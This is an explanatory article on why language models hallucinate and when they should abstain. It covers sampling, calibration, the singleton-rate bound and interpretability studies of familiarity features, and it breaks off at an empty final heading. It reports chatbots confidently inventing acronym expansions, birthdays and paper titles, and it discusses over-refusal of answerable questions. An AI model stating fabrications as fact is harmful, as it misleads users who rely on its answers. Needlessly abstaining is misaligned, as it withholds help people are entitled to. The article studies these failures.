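# Hallucination in language models: its causes, and the trade-off between answering and abstaining

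## What a hallucination is and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and all of them sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state correct answers. These falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong date, or a finding that isn't in the paper the user asked the model to summarise. The harm depends on the use, since a false drug dose can injure someone, while a false step in a computer-checked proof wastes a few seconds.

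Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*). GPT-5 replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which has no B, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. None of the chatbots searched the web, answered "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. In genetics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among many genomes as a single graph (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024, *Building pangenome graphs*).

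### From a prompt to an answer

The procedure behind those three answers is the same one that produces correct answers. First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, put the average token at about three quarters of an English word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, lay out the arithmetic that follows. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, and the list at the last position can carry information from everything before it. The model multiplies that list by a large table with one row for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of rows. Each row yields one raw score. A function called softmax then converts the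 scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities and is not learned in training. Finally, a decoder picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of zero) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens from the draw by keeping only the k most probable tokens or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

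Suppose the text so far is "PGGB stands for" and only three continuations are possible, with made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0. The continuation with a score of 0 is the start of the right answer.

| Temperature | "Polynomial" (score 2) | "Perfect" (score 1) | "Pan" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The token that the decoder picks joins the context, and the whole calculation runs again. Once the context includes "Polynomial", a mathematical-sounding word becomes likely to come next. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of twenty tokens. No corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of these, so the model composes its answer rather than looking it up. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. Many chatbots now add web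 search or other tools, which help, though Sharpton and colleagues point out that a model can still misread a page it has retrieved.

Setting the temperature to zero, which is often recommended for factual answers, makes answers more repeatable but does little else. In the table above, the false continuation has the highest score, so a lower temperature makes the model choose it over the true one more often. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses, states that a low temperature cannot prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, found that temperature had a negligible effect. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and zero gave the best accuracy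 in 60% of them. A model's best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the best and worst models, on the shorter documents, differed by more than 70. Even the best model under the best conditions fabricated an answer 1.19% of the time.

### What the two stages of training change

The trouble may lie mostly in the scores, which depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Two stages of training set these weights.

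In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and repeats this across the corpus. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) notes that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The result is a base model, which continues documents very well. Its spelling is nearly perfect because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. The expansion of a rare abbreviation follows no such pattern, and the paper proves that this lack of a pattern leads to false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true.

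Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, then on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often on automatic rewards for correct solutions. The model still scores and picks in the same loop, but the probabilities change. "I don't know" becomes more or less likely depending on what the examples and rewards favoured. The effects on truthfulness are mixed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) credit post-training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Sharpton and colleagues warn that it also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

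### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or not supported by the source the user supplied. Gibberish and requested fiction are not hallucinations.

The definition covers statements that contradict the material in the prompt, which specialists call intrinsic hallucinations, and statements that contradict the outside world, which they call extrinsic. In an intrinsic example from the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word, which has one D, was in the question. A more consequential case is a summary that attributes to a paper something the paper never reported. The PGGB answers are extrinsic, although Claude's is arguably intrinsic as well, because the name of the fund it gave has no B.

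The distinction matters because the two kinds need different checks. Anyone with the document can catch a statement that departs from it, but catching a false statement about the world takes knowledge that the user often lacked to begin with. A statement can also pass one check and fail the other. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it adds a true fact that isn't in its source, and a faithful summary of a mistaken report will repeat the mistake.

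Some writers prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination", because a human hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Confabulation is the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. In a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that the output of these models is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to the truth, so that even the true statements are true by accident. That description fits the token loop fairly well, since no step in the loop checks whether the output is true. It fits the calibration evidence discussed below less well, because the probabilities inside a base model carry information about whether an answer is right.

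### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer, and its reasons for declining can produce responses that look much the same. Abstention is declining for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know what PGGB stands for" or a request for more context. Safety refusal is declining because the request seems harmful, as when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. The model may well be able to answer such a request correctly, so a count of safety refusals doesn't measure how it handles questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

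Over-refusal, or false abstention, is the error of abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly. (Safety researchers use "over-refusal" for a different error, rejecting harmless requests that look dangerous.) Making a model more cautious tends to increase over-refusal, which is harder to notice than hallucination because the response contains no false statement.

When a model can abstain, no single number fully describes its performance. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, with abstentions counted as not correct. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. For example, two models might each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one answers the other 40 wrongly, while the second answers 5 wrongly and abstains on 35. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their error rates are 40% and 5%, which is a large difference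 for a pharmacist who relies on the answers.

### Calibration

Abstaining at the right times requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. The standard for such estimates is calibration. In the classic example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for forecasts of 10% or 80%. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out this requirement in 1982.

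Good calibration does not guarantee useful or correct answers. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a language model that always answers wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, has no calibration error even though it hallucinates every time.

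*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion weights. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They attribute the calibration to the pretraining loss. If a model gave 70% confidence to answers that were right only 60% of the time, a simple downward correction would lower its loss, and training tends to find such simple corrections.

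Post-training often undoes this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of the model Mistral-7B and found that one trained only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, while one that had also gone through preference training was significantly miscalibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence differently, as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer. The study put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. The base models made between 38 and 104 errors each at a confidence of 95% or more, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. When the researchers drew ten new answers to each question behind those confident errors, 68.4% of the errors in post-trained models came back as the identical false name, so asking again is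 an unreliable way to spot such errors.

Some of the increase reflects the models becoming more confident overall. In Mistral-7B, confident correct answers also rose, from 10.7% to 18.6% of questions, but confident errors rose much faster, from 0.4% to 6.1%. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, so the size of the increase may not carry over to the systems behind commercial chatbots, though the direction probably does. The 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for the much larger GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration afterwards.

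### When answering pays

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs, and a little algebra makes the dependence exact. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, where L is the penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) − L is greater than 0, which is to say when

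p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold. The table gives this threshold for several penalties, along with the expected score of answering at two values of p.

| Penalty L | Correctness threshold | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

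If wrong answers carry no penalty, giving an answer that has any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A penalty of 9 for each wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice even when the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

The idea predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern notation. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. This is equivalent to the threshold above. On that scale, an error scores 1 + L points less than a correct answer and an abstention scores 1 point less, so c is 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c is L/(1 + L).

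Chow's result assumes that the probabilities are known, so a poorly calibrated model can lose points by following the rule. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers but only 60% of them are right. With L at 9, the model answers under the rule because it appears to gain 0.5 points a question, but it actually loses an average of 3.

The value of L depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. If a proof checker or a laboratory test will catch a wrong attempt before anyone relies on it, L reflects only the resources needed to run the test. At L = 0.05 the threshold is just under 5%, so a model that is right only 10% of the time is still worth asking.

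## An unknown birthday: why training on true text still yields false statements

On 11 May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times, and the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Even a model trained on perfectly accurate text would probably have made up a date. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this claim for base models by comparing the task of writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

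### Recognising true statements

Kalai and colleagues define an "is it valid?" problem, in which the task is to label short statements, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Misspelt statements are easy to catch, but nothing about the date 4/1 connects it with Mia Holdner, so anyone who has never read about her can only guess, and will be wrong about half the time.

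Any language model can be used for this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and an error otherwise. A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers (ignoring leap years), so the cutoff is 1/364.

Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues then connects the model's score on the test with the text it writes:

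err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the test that it labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that does. For question answering, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

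The factor of 2 comes from considering the two ways to mislabel a statement. One way is to label a falsehood as valid. The model does this only if it gives the falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write that falsehood at least that often. Falsehoods fill half the test and there are |E| of them, so each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake is therefore at least twice as common in the model's writing as in its test results.

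Now suppose the model labels some true statements as errors, and that these make up 30% of the training distribution and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be true, since there are only |V| true statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false, so the share of false output is again about twice the share of the test that the model mislabels.

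The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model knows nobody's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, and the training text always gives a date. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff, so the model labels every date an error and gets the true half of the test wrong. Its δ is zero. By the theorem, its error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 0.5%, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

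The argument applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it uses tokens or neural networks or writes one word at a time.

### Why calibration matters

A language model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites its accurate training text. Both are consistent with the theorem because their miscalibration is large.

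Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. A model could recite the dates it has seen and answer "I don't know" about everyone else. All of its output would lie above the cutoff, but only 80% of the training distribution would, because the other 20% consists of true dates the model has never seen. So δ is 20 percentage points, which brings the lower bound down to zero.

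Pretraining steers models away from this safe behaviour. The reciting model gives zero probability to every true date it hasn't seen, so its pretraining loss on each is infinite. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of only 5.9 on a new birthday, although nearly all the birthdays it writes for people it has no data on will be false.

We can show that δ should be small by multiplying the probability of every statement above the cutoff by a number s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the model's share above the cutoff minus the training distribution's share, and δ is the size of that difference. If δ isn't zero, moving s slightly up or down lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss must have a δ of zero. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment,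 which is a weak assumption for a large network.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares the two shares at a single cutoff, and even the model that knew no birthdays met it. In principle, it is easy to measure by checking how often real and generated statements exceed the cutoff. Post-training often damages calibration, so we can't use the bound to work out how often a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has learned not to hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

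### Facts that appear only once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how often questions will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. This can't be counted directly from the text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. This is because a sighting picked at random from the log has a 20% chance of being of a species that appears nowhere among the other 99. Each sighting was itself a random draw, so this share estimates the chance that a new sighting will be of a species missing from a log of 99. Statisticians call the chance that the next sighting is of a new species the missing mass.

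Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to training text. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. Einstein's birthday appears many times and doesn't count, whereas a birthday that appears only in one obituary does. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all. The false answers need not be about people whose birthdays appear once, since a model could memorise all of those dates.

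The precise statement is Theorem 3. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The formula in *Nature* is the same as in the preprint, which numbers it Theorem 2. The supplementary proof by Kalai and colleagues also explains the 35: the general formula has 6 ln(3N/γ), where γ is the allowed chance of failure, and 6 ln 300 is about 34.2, which they round up.

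With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%. The bound is therefore 18.0%, minus any miscalibration. The table shows the same calculation for other corpus sizes.

| Training examples | Sample-size term | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | −13.5% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% |
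| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Below roughly 330,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative and therefore useless. A model trained on a small corpus may still hallucinate a great deal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The bound is close to the best possible for large corpora. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it picks at random among the possible answers, and it abstains as often as the training distribution does. With the numbers above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

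Training can't depend on the birthday of someone who isn't in the text, so the proof treats that birthday as if it were chosen after training. No model can do better than chance on a date chosen later. This is why Theorem 3 assumes that all possible answers are equally likely to be right and that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training text is true, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

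The problem remains however many honest "I don't know"s the training text contains, because a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time.

The 20% figure is only an illustration. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who introduced the singleton argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give two reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Developers try to remove duplicates from training text, and in many kinds of data the share of items that occur once stays roughly constant as the data grow. Minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

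### Testing the singleton account

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the account on models small enough to control completely. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers varied how often records repeated, which moved the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the proportion of generated records that were false increased almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

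A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%. These models became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common, so their figure could be lower. Miao and Kearns didn't try to verify the inequality because the size of each effect varied too much between models and datasets. Part of the hallucination also came from the bigram model's short context, which makes it easy to attach the wrong director to a film. Models with longer contexts hallucinated less, but the overall pattern was the same.

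The researchers then fine-tuned four small neural language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Here too, models hallucinated less when the training data had fewer one-off facts. The researchers tested the calibration part of the theory by deliberately making models overconfident. In the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

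In both GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is. So miscalibration makes less hallucination possible, as the theory predicts, but doesn't guarantee it.

These experiments support the link between one-off facts and hallucination, at least for small models and tidy, artificial facts. They are not fully independent of the theory, since the published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. If the link also holds for large models, simple counts on the training data could give an estimate of a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out.

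### Errors that the singleton bound does not explain

Many hallucinations are unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, although the question contained all the information it needed. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a poor model, not a lack of data.

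Theorem 1 covers such cases, because a model that represents a problem badly will also do badly on the "is it valid?" test. The clearest example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" give it the same input, "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, its error rate is at least 50%, however much text it is trained on.

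Invented references are harder to explain. A paper's title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so titles should have a low singleton rate, yet chatbots have often made them up. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. The dissertation is actually "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from 2001. Kalai and Vempala say their bound doesn't account for this kind of error. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else it learns. That is plausible and would explain why looking titles up in a database helps even when the database contains nothing beyond the training text, but neither paper tests it.

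The theorems assume the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain them, so real error rates can be higher than the bounds. Unlike a rare birthday, a popular misconception appears many times in the text, so the model learns it well. Other errors arise when a question looks like a familiar one but isn't. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

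Finally, teaching a model new facts after pretraining can make it less truthful. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly. Hallucination fell at first, then rose as the model memorised them, so stopping training early avoided much of the harm. Hallucination probably rose because the training rewarded the model for giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

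Other studies are consistent with this. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model tends to treat unfamiliar questions the way fine-tuning taught it to treat unfamiliar examples, so its responses depend heavily on the answers developers attach to those examples. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained models on a synthetic recall task and found that fine-tuning on new facts quickly damaged the model's memory of old ones. The singleton bound does not apply to these findings because it concerns only pretraining.

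### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". Their result is an earlier form of Theorem 3, without questions or abstentions. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and applies only to calibrated models. They expect post-training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated.

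According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala define a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination. They say they chose this definition to keep the notation simple and that their result would still hold with a separate list of true facts.

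Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much stronger claim, which is that no training method or design can ever eliminate hallucination. Their proof comes from the theory of computation and uses a method called diagonalisation. List every possible model and every possible question, then define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. With three models and three questions it looks like this:

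| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

This construction makes every model wrong at least once, even if the list of models is infinite. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of every model listed so far, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

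The mathematics is sound, but it has little to do with birthdays. The proof starts from the models' answers and constructs a truth that contradicts them, rather than starting from facts about the world and showing that models get them wrong. It also counts any mismatch with that truth as a hallucination, whether or not the answer is plausible or confident. The most practical part concerns problems that are too hard to compute. For example, a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can't list all strings of length n made from two characters, because there are 2ⁿ of them.

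Xu and colleagues also make two large concessions. The first is that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times before it answers a question outside its training data. The second is that their main theorem doesn't cover models that receive outside knowledge, such as chatbots that can search the web or a database.

Later papers have repeated the stronger claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination pervasive because it occurs on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers a model asked to write a sentence it cannot write, and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. A refusal does fail the task, but it makes no false statement, so it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

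A language model doesn't have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that doesn't, which consists of a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It can say what 3 + 8 is and give the chemical symbol for gold, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It doesn't contradict their theorem because it isn't calibrated. It is harder to avoid falsehoods while remaining useful. Few people would pay to use this model, and related theorems suggest that avoiding every invalid output can make a model lose much of the range of its valid ones.

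Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version, but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, a model might fail on all of the infinitely many prompts longer than a billion characters, and no user would ever notice. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes. They argue that when a real chatbot hallucinates, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a law of computation.

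The three proofs can all be correct, because they assume different things:

| Proof | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Independent, error-free documents with at most one fact each; far more plausible falsehoods than facts; no unseen fact much likelier than the others; no prompts | A calibrated model hallucinates at least about as often as facts appear once in its training data |
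| Xu and colleagues | A computable model that learns only from pairs of inputs and outputs; the truth can be any computable function, with one right output per input | For every model there is some truth on which it fails infinitely often |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Enough accurate training data; a suitable training method; some prior knowledge of how long prompts are; at least one acceptable output for every prompt | The probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes |

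Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution that the model is supposed to match, so Suzuki and colleagues seem wrong to set the singleton result aside as a case in which the training data and the real world differ. The two results are easier to reconcile through the missing mass. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about patterns in the truth, so in the worst case a model can be reliably right only about questions whose answers it has seen. "Enough" data must therefore cover nearly everything users will ask. As coverage improves, the missing mass shrinks, and so does the singleton bound.

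Training text already covers country capitals well, and models rarely get them wrong. But if a birthday has never appeared in print, a larger corpus won't help, and a model can reliably avoid giving a false date only by abstaining.

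## A familiar name: how a model decides internally whether to answer

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can avoid inventing one only if it internally distinguishes people it has read about from people it hasn't. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They describe it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

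The researchers break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to occur with one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of basketball. They name each feature after the texts that activate it. They then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model produces a particular word. To check the tracing, they artificially strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the answer changes.

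### Haiku abstains by default

When the researchers ran Haiku as a base model on the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Such text usually goes on to name a sport, so a sport is a reasonable continuation even if the name is unfamiliar. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

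A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features respond to passages in which an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. They also receive direct input from features that respond to the chat format, so they seem to be active at the start of any conversation. "Unknown name" features strengthen them and also appear to be on by default whenever a name comes up.

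When the prompt names Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Because Haiku abstains unless something familiar suppresses the abstention, it doesn't have to detect that it lacks a fact.

The researchers could switch the model between answering and declining. When they turned up the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned down the same features for the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

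This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, more weakly than in the Jordan question but apparently enough to inhibit the "can't answer" group. When the researchers heavily suppressed those features, the model eventually abstained. Haiku did have information about Karpathy, but not the title of a paper, and a signal tied to a person's name can't show which facts about that person are available. ChatGPT's false title for Adam Kalai's dissertation may be the same kind of error, though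 that is a guess.

This account of Haiku is only partial. Lindsey and colleagues had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain on Jordan. They also chose examples on which their method worked, and report many others on which it didn't. In another study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, asking the model to play a preschool child raised its "I don't know" features on a question it could answer by default. These features therefore partly reflect what kind of reply suits the situation, as well as what the model has learned.

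### The same signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then searched the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Across all four categories, one direction in these lists was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones. The "unknown" direction responded to the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers acknowledge that the known and unknown labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess a fact about someone it has no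 information on.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model (2 billion weights) 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised abstention to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the weights reduced abstention sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to abstain, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new response.

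A model may register internally that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve chat models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using the model's internal activity before it wrote a word. Yet only one of the twelve, Gemma-4-12B, abstained without intervention. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers and was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the real names. In an earlier set of names, adding or subtracting a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B could raise abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lower it on unknown ones from 73% to zero. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly found that some models asked about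 people often declined when the name was obscure, while others always produced a confident biography.

Larger models also seem to use such a signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-weight Qwen and DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, first with no option to abstain, while the researchers recorded its confidence, and then with that option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other factors they considered, such as the topic or type of question. In Gemma, boosting an internal confidence signal made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more.

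This is close to the threshold rule that Chow derived for pattern recognition, but a model's threshold may not be sensible. In one multiple-choice test, every question had a correct option, but the prompt urged caution and warned that some might not have one. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions.

### The commit-abstain circuit

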